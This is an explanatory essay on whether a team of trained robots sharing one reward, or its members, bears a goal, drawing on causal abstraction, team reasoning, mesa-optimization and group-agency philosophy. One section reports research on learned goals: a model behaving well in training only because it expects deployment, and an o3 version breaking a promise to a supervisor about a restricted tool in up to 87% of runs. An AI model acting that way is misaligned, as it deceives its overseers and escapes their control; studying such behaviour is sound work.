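The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which describes when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. A causal model gives each variable a rule for how it depends on the others. An intervention overrides one of these rules and sets the variable directly. In a detailed model of the warehouse, each robot's policy and the payoff table are separate variables. In a simple model, one driver controls both robots.

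To compare the two models we need a translation τ, which turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, and a translation ω, which turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. Write V for what happens in the detailed model and V* for what happens in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V)) after y in the detailed model = P(V*) after ω(y) in the simple model

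So if a manager changes the payoffs, both robots should do what the one-driver model predicts for the same change. If either model has several equilibria, the full sets have to match. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the simple model also corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one.

An appendix applies this test to two players who share one utility function. In the detailed model, each player chooses 0 or 1 as a best response to the other. In the simple model, a single agent chooses both numbers to maximize the same utility. Jørgensen and colleagues use the payoffs of Hi-Lo, which are 2 when both choices are 1, 1 when both are 0, and 0 otherwise. The detailed model then has two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the simple model has only (1, 1). The simple model is therefore not a valid abstraction, even though the two players have identical payoffs.

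This result depends on which payoffs the manager can set. If the manager could only set payoffs under which one choice is best whatever the other robot does, as in the revised helping game, the one-driver model would predict correctly. Over that range of payoffs, the pair would count as a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues hold that any such restriction on ω has to come from the context. Their result also concerns only what best response permits, and a particular pair of robots might still always end up in the north. Where learners trained on Hi-Lo settle depends on how they learn, which equilibrium models leave out.

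The two players pass the test if they choose in a different way. Under first-mover rationality, each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice by playing a best response. A then chooses the action a that maximizes

max over b of U(a, b)

where b ranges over B's actions. If A goes north, B's best adaptation is to go north, which gives 2. If A goes south, B's best adaptation is to go south, which gives 1. So A goes north, and B does the same for the same reason. Only one solution remains, and it is the one that a single agent would choose. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that we can view these players as a collective agent. The reward is the same as before, so the difference lies entirely in how the members choose.

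Both players assume that they move first, which may seem odd because neither sees the other's choice. Gold and Colman describe a related form, strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which players act as though others could anticipate their choices but need not believe it. Assuming this does no harm in Hi-Lo, because both players end up where each assumed the other would be. But it can go wrong when the best outcomes tie. If both docks shipped two crates an hour, each robot would find north and south equally good, and A might go north while B went south. A single driver would just pick a dock, but two first movers need something more, such as a shared rule for breaking ties.

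### A reward that neither part pursues

A group can also be a collective agent without a common reward. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an actor-critic learner. In their one-step version, the actor chooses between two actions, the action affects which of two states results, and the state determines the chance of a reward of 1. The critic predicts the reward q(a) for each action a. The actor's payoff is the prediction for the action it takes. The critic's payoff is −(r − q(a))², where r is the reward, so the critic gains from accuracy but not from high rewards. If the critic's predictions were all too high, the actor's payoff would rise even though the reward didn't.

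Suppose the chance of a reward is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 30% of the time, and action 1 does so 80% of the time. An accurate critic predicts

- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for action 0, and
- 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 for action 1.

The actor takes action 1, as a single agent maximizing the reward would. Swapping the chances of reward in the two states changes the predictions to 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and the single agent choose the same action for every setting of these probabilities, so one reward-maximizing agent is a strong abstraction of the pair.

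This solves a puzzle about incentives. According to a standard test for single agents, neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world, yet the whole system seems to have one, because the state determines the reward. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could model the pair as a single agent, but didn't show why this was legitimate. An engineer who checked the actor and the critic separately would miss the system's incentive.

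The proof assumes a critic that is accurate about both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. A critic that learned only from the actions the actor tried might keep a prediction for action 1 that was far too low. The actor would then keep taking action 0, the critic would be right about action 0, and nothing would cause either to change. They would be stuck in the same way as two robots at the south dock.

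### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that rules collective agency out. Suppose a strong abstraction represents a group as one decision-maker. That decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent, one that behaves differently in at least two contexts, if two conditions hold:

- No member's policy ever changes in response to the rest of the system.
- The translation loses no information about what the group's actions depend on, such as what its members observe.

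Without the condition about lost information, we could mistake a change in the group's surroundings for a change in the group itself. Suppose two robots slow down for red boxes but not for blue ones, and a simple model records only "box". If the manager replaces most of the blue boxes with red ones, the group will look more cautious in the model, even though neither robot's policy has changed.

The theorem matters for trained teams because engineers often freeze the weights once training ends. A frozen robot can still steer round a box that its camera shows, but in this framework it is following one fixed policy, which stays the same if somebody changes the payoffs. A pair of frozen robots therefore isn't a non-trivial agent under the theorem's conditions. By the same definition, neither robot is one alone, so this doesn't favour the view that the members have the goal. A team could count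 as an agent if it is still learning, or if its members recompute their policies when the payoffs change.

### Countries as single agents

Many groups will meet such a test only approximately, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a one-agent model predicts a group. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q, and a citizen's utility is

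aq − bq² − dQ²

where Q is the world's total pollution and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. They then reduced the citizens' values of a by varying amounts, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium. The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 of these changes how to translate a shift in the citizens' preferences into a shift in the country's. The table gives the average errors on 500 new changes, added up over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any change.

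| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and monetary transfers make honest reporting their best choice. The country then picks the level with the highest total utility. Utilities of this form add up to a utility of the same form, so each country is exactly equivalent to one agent, and the small remaining error comes from estimating that agent's preferences. The median rule doesn't guarantee this equivalence, but the one-agent model still predicts its outcomes well.

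Under the random dictator rule, the country follows one citizen drawn by lot. A rational agent is always in charge, but it changes with each draw, so no fixed set of preferences predicts the outcome. Part of this failure is due to how Jørgensen and colleagues measured error. Any single prediction of a lottery's outcome will often be far off, and the baseline's error is also almost four times as large as under the other rules.

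Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, so the percentages are weak evidence about real countries. But the citizens' varied preferences stay the same under all three rules, and only the way of combining them changes. A common team reward, by contrast, gives the members identical preferences and leaves open how their choices combine.

### Asking what "we" should do

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that people solve Hi-Lo by team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" The answer in Hi-Lo is that both should choose Hi, and each player then does its part. Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument that any member of a group S can follow, where U is the group's payoff function:

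1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as large as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.
5. So I should choose my part of A.

Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A member identifies with a team S if it thinks of S as a single unit pursuing a single objective.

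A common team reward can at best supply premise 3 and, if the members also know the payoffs, premise 4, but not premise 2. Bacharach's distinction between a team benefactor and a team reasoner, which Petersson explains, concerns this gap. A team benefactor wants what is best for the team and asks "What should I do for us?" In Hi-Lo, the benefactor's answer still depends on what the other player will do. A team reasoner asks which combination of actions is best and then does its part in that combination. Sharing a reward changes what members want, whereas team reasoning also changes whom they regard as making the choice.

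The argument also depends on the other members reasoning in the same way. In Bacharach's theory, each player does so only with some probability ω. Suppose a robot that isn't a team reasoner goes south. If team reasoners go north, the pair gets 2 when both robots are team reasoners, 1 when neither is, and 0 when only one is. The average is 2ω² + (1 − ω)², which exceeds the 1 they get by always going south only if ω is above 2/3. So when teammates are unreliable, the right answer to "What should we do?" may be to go south.

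Under Sugden's stricter condition, members do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. In later work Sugden accepts any convention that is better for everybody than what each could guarantee alone, even if it isn't the best available. Gold and Colman note that both players choosing Lo can then count as a solution to Hi-Lo. This version of team reasoning no longer singles out the outcome that a single controller would choose.

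Identical payoffs also don't require anyone to start reasoning as a team. For Bacharach, identifying with a group is a psychological process that a situation may trigger. Sugden treats it as a choice, but one that instrumental rationality, which concerns the best means to given ends, can't assess. Gold and Colman explain that any such assessment has to start from either the individual's goals or the group's, and which of these to use is the question at issue.

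### Whether the team becomes the agent

If all the members are reliable team reasoners and one combination of actions is best, they choose what a single agent would choose, even when the payoffs change. The one-agent model therefore predicts their choices correctly, and by Jørgensen and colleagues' standard they form a collective agent.

A single game of Hi-Lo may not show whether this is the case. Gold and Sugden point out that two players who each give the other's options equal odds will both choose Hi as individuals, just as two team reasoners will. Changing the game can separate them. Suppose that a robot arriving alone at the north dock jams it and costs the team 2, and that each robot may also wait, which earns nothing. A robot that gives its partner's three options equal odds now values them as follows:

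- Going north is worth (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67.
- Going south is worth (−2 + 1 + 0)/3 = −0.33.
- Waiting is worth (−2 + 0 + 0)/3 = −0.67.

Two robots that choose this way go south, while two team reasoners still go north. This is a reason to look at how a team responds to changes, not only how well it scores.

Several philosophers would accept all this and still deny that the team is an agent. Gold and Sugden write that they make no "ontological or metaphysical claims" and are describing a kind of reasoning that individuals use. Their companion piece, *Theories of Team Agency*, explores the stronger idea that a team can be an agent in its own right. On Petersson's account, the switch to "we" happens in the head of one individual, who forms an intention from the group's perspective. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that when we credit a group with solving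 a problem, we need only suppose that several agents brought about the result, not that there is a further agent above them. Duijf (2017), in *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, shows that team reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain kind of intention that members can hold as individuals. If Duijf is right, the behaviour alone doesn't require us to posit a new agent.

Others set additional conditions. List and Pettit, for instance, require a group agent to have states that represent the world and states that motivate it.

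These objections are strong against the idea that the team has a mind apart from its members' minds, but weaker against the more modest claim that the team bears a goal, in the sense that attributing the goal to the team best explains and predicts its behaviour. A single agent has parts too. Gold and Colman note that decision theorists sometimes model a person as a series of momentary selves, whose preferences may differ and who may fail to coordinate, yet most people still think of the person as the agent. The actor-critic learner also has two parts with different objectives. If having parts that choose separately disqualified a team, it would also disqualify many of the individuals we compare teams with.

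Even if a pair is a collective agent whenever the payoffs change, we may need to model its members separately to predict what happens when one of them changes. Suppose somebody reprograms A so that it always goes south. The one-driver model can't represent this change, because it has settings for the pair's joint policy and the payoffs but none for one robot's part of the policy. The result depends on how B chooses. If B finds out and plays a best response, it goes south too and the team gets 1, but if B keeps to its part of the original plan, the team gets 0. Gold and Sugden also describe a restricted form of team reasoning, based on the philosopher Donald Regan's work, in which the cooperating members choose the best plan available given what everybody else does. A restricted team reasoner who knew about A would also go south.

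## The view that a reward fixes no goal at either level

A trained robot's learned goal, meaning what it actually pursues, may differ from what its engineers rewarded. If so, a common team reward does not determine the goal of the team or of its members. The arguments so far have treated the reward as something that the team or its members pursue. The biological theory substituted reward for fitness, and the game tables used it as each robot's payoff.

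### What training rewards and what the result pursues

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known statement of the problem, and it concerns a single learner. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what its designers or its training optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

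Training a neural network involves at least one optimizer, the learning algorithm, which searches through possible weights. Its criterion is the base objective, usually the expected return in reinforcement learning. Sometimes the trained network also runs a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. Engineers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to work well in the training environments.

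Their example is a robot that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A reward for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in training, so the trained robot might seek doors or red things. Nobody can tell which until the robot enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

In REINFORCE, the reward enters the adjustment αγᵗG∇log π(a|h) only through the return G. Suppose engineers train the same network twice with the same random choices, rewarding doors in one run and red things in the other. As long as all the doors are red and nothing else is, every return, and therefore every adjustment, is the same in both runs. The two runs end with identical weights, so the difference between the two rewards can't explain anything the network does afterwards.

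Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that we shouldn't expect learners to pursue reward at all. When a robot puts rubbish in a bin and gets a reward, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as a rule to reach for rubbish when the camera shows some. This process need not create a computation about reward. A robot that always works in a blue room needn't come to care about blue walls, and Turner sees no more reason for it to care about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

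Some object that because training selects for high reward, it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, such as reaching the door or reaching something red. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet it didn't produce animals that aim to leave as many as possible. Hubinger and colleagues make the same comparison, mentioning people who choose not to have children, but they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

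Turner limited the claim to methods like REINFORCE. For some other methods, there are proofs that learning ends in a policy that maximizes reward, but they require more exploration than a real robot could survive. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also said that he hadn't analysed language models, which begin reinforcement learning after training on text, some of it about reward. If a model can already reason about what will earn a high score, training can strengthen that reasoning.

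### How closely trained models follow their reward

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the goals that agents learned in small mazes. Each agent earned 1 for reaching a target with a particular colour and shape, and lost 0.1 for every other move. Some agents had one target throughout, while others had a second training stage with a new target. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first, in 100 runs for each of 276 pairs of objects.

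They checked whether these choices were consistent by giving each object a score s and modelling the probability of choosing object 1 over object 2 as

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

so that an object scoring one point higher wins about 73% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had fairly coherent preferences, though nothing in training required their choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent.

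But the last reward didn't determine these preferences. Agents still valued features of their first target after a second stage in which those features earned nothing. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more and valued the second target's new features less. For example, an agent that learned to seek red crosses and then black crosses would value black less than one whose first target was neither black nor a cross. Reversing the order of the stages could also change the final preferences. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model of each agent's training history. So learned goals need not be random, but the reward function alone isn't enough to predict them.

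Research on language models gives some support to the opposite view. An automated grader often scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell these apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse.

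They did this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Documents imply that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents imply that the grader rewards honesty |
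| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, describes the same pattern in a second test, where the model is worse off if it refuses to falsify reports. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

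These results count against the idea that training leaves models indifferent to whatever scores them. They don't show that the models care about the reward itself, since Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses it to get something else. The model's response to the grader also varied over the run. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent regardless of what they implied about the grader, which may explain part of the early result.

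Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose that a motive gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that training then strengthens. Quite different motives can therefore survive the same training. A model might seek reward, it might have an unrelated long-term aim and behave well in training because it expects to be deployed, or it might have a bundle of narrow habits that together cover all the training tasks. Broader training can narrow the choice, because training tends to favour more general motives whenever a model meets a task for which it has no habit. But seeking reward and seeking a distant aim can both be general enough to survive broader training.

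### One reward and several learned goals

None of this evidence comes from teams trained on a common reward, but the argument applies to them too, and a team has more places where learned goals can differ. Suppose robots A and B each carry four parcels an hour to a dock at the north wall. Each might learn to take parcels to the dock, or to take them to the north wall. Both goals lead to the same behavior during training, when the common reward is always 8, but they lead to different behavior once the manager moves the dock to the south wall.

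| A's learned goal | B's learned goal | Common reward in training | Common reward after the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take parcels to the dock | Take parcels to the dock | 8 | 8 |
| Take parcels to the dock | Take parcels to the north wall | 8 | 4 |
| Take parcels to the north wall | Take parcels to the dock | 8 | 4 |
| Take parcels to the north wall | Take parcels to the north wall | 8 | 0 |

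The reward does not favour any of the four combinations. With ten candidate goals for each robot, there would be a hundred combinations. Each robot's learned goal is an implicit objective, which nobody wrote down and an observer has to infer from what the robot does. Hubinger and colleagues' related notion, the behavioral objective, is the reward function that an ideal method would recover from behaviour.

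The view that the members have the goal treats the robots as separate optimizers whose objectives match because their payoffs are identical. But the payoffs are identical only in the engineers' records, and the robots' implicit objectives may differ. If A pursues the dock and B pursues the north wall, their objectives matched only while the dock was in the north. Team reasoning has the same problem, because it requires every member to want to maximize the same group payoff.

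More training after the move would probably fix B. Both robots would now get a reward of 4, which doesn't show which of them is at fault. But A's four parcels arrive whatever B does, so if B occasionally went south, the total would be higher than when it went north, and REINFORCE would make trips south more probable. This correction works only for changes that training includes.

Running the same network in both robots would reduce the differences but not rule them out. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a motive may operate only in some contexts, so the same network might pursue the dock when it runs the robot in the left aisle and the north wall when it runs the robot in the right aisle.

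Even members that do care about reward could care about it in conflicting ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward for the current episode from one that wants training to reinforce each of its own actions. Under a common reward, members of the first kind would share an objective, but members of the second kind might not. Some algorithms estimate each member's contribution and strengthen one member's actions more than another's after the same reward, so each member of the second kind would prefer the credit to go to itself.

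### Goals that depend on a frame

The third position, as described so far, includes the assumption that each robot has a definite learned goal, even if the reward doesn't determine it. On a more radical version, this assumption is also open to question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. With the physical stance, we predict a thermostat's behavior from its materials and wiring, and with the design stance, from what its makers built it to do. With the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs. Dennett holds, roughly, that a system counts as an agent when it is useful to treat it as one.

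Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer has to make first. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and try to show that each involves such a choice.

- **A boundary.** A person using a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what we are studying. In the warehouse, we could draw the boundary around A, around both robots, or around the robots and the algorithm that trains them.
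- **Being the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Formal methods for telling these apart depend on which variables the causal model contains. A model with one variable for the pair's joint action can't identify A as a separate source.
- **A goal.** We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Since any behaviour also fits a reward that is always zero, we need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to pick out meaningful goals.
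- **Adaptation.** A robot with frozen weights counts as adaptive if it is enough that its actions change with what it observes, but not if its policy has to change.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and that they have yet to give a precise definition of a frame or a formal proof.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds a problem about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. The paper concludes that several attributions can be equally valid if each gives good predictions in its own context. Looking inside the system may not help either. In one experiment, the researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it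 had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that this may be due to the type of classifier, and they tried only simple networks.

The paper also discusses two mice that both benefit if either finds the cheese, which is close to a common team reward. It treats this case as simple because, it claims, one mouse's payoff doesn't depend on what the other decides. That can't be true of a common team reward, since B's deliveries raise A's reward, and in Hi-Lo A's right choice depends entirely on B's.

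Some frames predict better than others, which gives us a reason to ask whether the team or its members have the goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could develop Dennett's idea into a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but they don't settle on one. In the table above, the claim that the team pursues deliveries predicts a total of 8 after the move. If A pursues the dock and B the north wall, the total is 4, so the claim is wrong, whoever makes it. A description of each robot's goal correctly predicts 4.

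If both robots pursue the dock, the two descriptions predict equally well what happens when the dock moves. The team description is shorter, but it won't help if somebody replaces B. The question therefore has an answer, but the answer depends on which changes we want to predict, much as the predictive test for collective agents depends on which interventions it covers. This means giving up the idea that the goal has exactly one bearer regardless of what anybody wants to know. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is open to using measures of goals as practical tools in this way, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them.

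### Checking a team against conditions for a group agent

Some philosophers hold that a group can be an agent in a more literal sense. Christian List, building on work with Philip Pettit, defines an agent as something with

1. representational states, which encode how things are,
2. motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and
3. a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both.

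Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, explains that List regards firms, courts and states as agents in this sense, because social scientists represent them as goal-directed and couldn't otherwise make sense of what they do.

After training, robots A and B each act only on what they have observed. A's network holds information about A's aisle, and B's network about B's. This division doesn't by itself rule out counting the two networks together as the team's representation of the warehouse, since a single brain also spreads its information over many cells. But in a brain, information in one part can affect what other parts do. If B sees that the dock has closed and has no way of telling A, A will keep driving there, so the team has that information only in the sense that one of its members does.

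The common reward belongs to the training procedure rather than to the trained robots, so it is a poor candidate for the team's motivational state. Some algorithms also train a critic that receives all the members' observations and estimates the team's future reward. The critic is a better candidate because it ranks situations by how good they are for the team, but engineers usually discard it after training. The team then has only whatever each robot has learned to pursue, and those learned goals may differ.

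The team does act on its environment, because the robots' joint actions move parcels. But List's third condition also requires those actions to depend on the states described in the first two conditions. When A chooses using only A's states and B using only B's, the team meets the third condition at best partly.

A central controller that steered both robots and kept an estimate of the team's future reward would easily meet all three conditions. So might a team whose members exchange messages and agree on plans. The reward could be the same in all these cases, so on List's account it isn't what makes a group an agent, and organization matters more. The philosopher Peter French made a similar point about companies. On his account, which Fourie also describes, a corporation's organizational chart and decision-making rules combine the intentions of individual people into a corporate decision.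 Two robots have nothing comparable unless engineers build it or training produces it.

### Goals that no member has

List's conditions require more than successful prediction. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, instead follow Dennett and ascribe goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. In their example, it may be unreasonable to model a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony could predict its behaviour very well.

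They apply the idea to bots that moderate a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. Together, they might systematically shift users' political views, as though the group had that aim. These bots have no common team reward, so group goals of this kind don't depend on one.

A common reward can produce something similar. Suppose A has learned to clear boxes from aisles, whether or not there are any parcels, and B has learned to pick up parcels and follow any clear aisle to its end. Neither robot pursues deliveries, yet the pair keeps delivering parcels when boxes fall in new places. Assuming a goal of delivering parcels lets us predict the pair's behavior across these changes, but not the behavior of either robot by itself. The prediction fails for the pair too if the manager moves the dock, because B will still drive to the end of its aisle.

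Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of such goals quite speculative. In 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The demonstrations they cite are simpler, such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. They also note that methods for finding goals inside a single system may not work for groups.

### How the other two positions reply

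People who locate the goal in the team can accept that members' learned goals vary. They can say this variation is the best evidence for their view, because a common reward depends only on what the members achieve together. Training allows robot A to clear boxes for any motive as long as the pair's total stays high, so it constrains the pair's joint behaviour more tightly than it constrains either robot.

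This is a good reply for the training environments, but it doesn't show that the team would pursue the same result elsewhere. Two robots that both pursue the north wall performed perfectly in training but deliver nothing after the move. Defenders could include the learning algorithm in the system and point out that this larger system would soon recover. But then the system that pursues deliveries would include the engineers' parcel counter and the training procedure as well as the team.

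Those who locate the goal in the members can cite Manuel Velasquez, a critic of French. According to Fourie, Velasquez holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation only carries out their intentions and helps to shape them. Similarly, every movement in the warehouse comes from A's policy or B's. If either robot searches for plans, its mesa-objective is in its own network, and the pair has at most a behavioral objective, as a bottle cap does. Hammond and colleagues concede that a group's objectives supervene on those of its members, meaning that the group's objectives can't differ unless the members' do.

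Supervenience doesn't settle the matter, though, because each robot's goals also depend on the weights in its network, and we don't conclude that the weights have the goals instead. Velasquez's own argument is that people have intentions in the full sense because they have conscious minds, while groups have them only "as if". Unless the robots are conscious, this argument leaves A and B with only as-if goals, like the team. The case for the members then depends on how separate their policies are, which varies from team to team. It is strong for two networks that never communicate and weaker for copies of one network that plan together.

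## Whether members hand their fitness over to the group

People who attribute the goal to the team and people who attribute it to the members disagree about what a shared fate does to the parts of a group. A common team reward may only align the members' stakes, in which case each member still has a stake of its own and is a plausible bearer of the goal. Or it may remove their separate stakes, so that only the team can gain or lose, which leaves the team as the only candidate.

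Biologists call the stronger idea the export of fitness. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod worked it out for the change from single cells to multicellular organisms, and Okasha extended it. A chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2007) describes such transitions as moving fitness from the old individuals to the new one they make up. Wilmsen and Kost's claim that fitness stops being a property of the parts is a recent version. Critics reply that no fitness moves from the parts to the whole.

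### Two meanings of group fitness

Bourrat (2015), in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, sets out Okasha's distinction between two meanings of a group's fitness. It can mean the average number of offspring cells per member, or the number of offspring groups, whatever their size. Suppose colonies P and Q have 100 cells each, and P produces one daughter colony of 300 cells while Q produces two of 100 cells each. P is fitter in the first sense, with three offspring cells per member to Q's two, but Q is fitter in the second because it has twice as many daughter colonies.

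Okasha describes a transition in three stages. At first, a group's fitness is the average of its members' fitness. Later the group has offspring groups, but their number is still proportional to the members' average fitness. In the last stage the two are no longer proportional, and Okasha holds that nobody could then work out the group's fitness from its members' fitness, even in principle. On this account, selection among groups has by then become a separate process.

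### Specialists that score zero

Michod's model shows how the proportion could break down. A cell's viability v measures how well it survives, and its fertility b measures how well it reproduces if it survives. The cell's fitness is v × b, because a cell that fails at either leaves no descendants. For a group, Michod adds up the viabilities and the fertilities separately and multiplies the two totals. For two cells, the group's fitness is

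G = (v₁ + v₂) × (b₁ + b₂)

| Pair | Cell 1 (v, b) | Cell 2 (v, b) | Fitness of each cell | Fitness of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two generalists | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Two specialists | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

In the pair of specialists, cell 1 only keeps the colony alive, as the somatic (body) cells of an animal do. Cell 2 only reproduces, as germ cells do. Multiplying out the formula shows where the group's fitness comes from:

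G = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + v₁b₂ + v₂b₁

The terms v₁b₁ and v₂b₂ are the cells' own fitness. The other two combine the viability of one cell with the fertility of the other. For the generalists, all four terms are 0.16. For the specialists, G consists only of v₁b₂.

Specializing gives a higher score only if a cell that splits its effort does badly at both jobs. If a generalist could reach (0.6, 0.6), two of them would score 1.44 and beat the specialists. At (0.5, 0.5), two generalists would tie with the specialists.

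A group of two identical generalists always has four times the fitness of one cell (0.64 is 4 × 0.16), so it is in Okasha's middle stage. The specialists each have a fitness of 0 but their group has a fitness of 1, which is not a multiple of 0, so their group has left that stage. Michod therefore held that ending the conflict among cells isn't enough to make a new individual. Policing can end the conflict, and so can growing each colony from one cell, which makes all the members clones. But unless the cells divide the labour, the group's fitness stays proportional to theirs. A common reward likewise removes conflict within a trained team but doesn't, by itself, divide the labour.

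### Whether the zeros are real

Bourrat objects that the model uses "viability" and "fertility" in different senses for cells and for groups. His example is *Volvox*, a green alga that lives as a ball of cells. Its somatic cells keep the colony afloat, and its germ cells found new colonies. The somatic cells survive and divide while the colony grows, so they do have offspring, and the 0 in (1, 0) can only mean that they contribute nothing to the group's fertility. Taking the 0 in (0, 1) literally causes a bigger problem, because a germ cell with no viability would die before it could reproduce, and the group would have no offspring either.

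The zeros would be correct for a specialist cell that had to live alone. Bourrat accepts this, but he points out that the cell's actual fitness isn't zero just because it would have been zero alone. Similarly, most people would have died in infancy if nobody had fed them, but that doesn't make their fitness zero.

He also argues that somatic cells reproduce in a broad sense. If a colony has too few of them, adding one leads to more cells in the next generation, even though the added cell passes on none of its material. Someone who thinks that parents must pass material to their offspring can reject this argument. His point about kin selection is harder to reject. Because the cells of a colony are clones, a somatic cell has inclusive fitness through the germ cells' offspring. This fits Gardner and Grafen's view that clones keep their own objectives, which coincide.

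Shelton and Michod (2020) reply in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* that Bourrat has misread the model. They explain that the zeros stand for counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have outside the group. They quote the original 2006 modelling paper, in which Michod and his co-authors wrote that a cell with high fertility and low viability "would have a low fitness by itself". They concede that Michod left out the "would" in a 2005 paper, which probably caused some of the confusion.

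Shelton and Michod also defend the way the model translates between levels, at least for the earliest colonies of algae, where a cell's effort to survive plausibly helps the colony survive in the same way. But the model's trade-off between v and b depends on how many cells the colony has, so even these numbers are not purely what a cell would achieve alone. They leave this problem open.

So neither side now holds that the cells of a living *Volvox* have zero fitness. They still disagree about whether it makes sense to say that fitness passes from cells to groups. An experiment with bacteria seemed to show such a transfer.

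### Mats of bacteria

When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in small glass vials of broth, some mutants produce a glue that holds daughter cells together, and they form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so further mutants that stop making it spread through the mat while still benefiting from it. These mutants eventually weaken the mat until it collapses.

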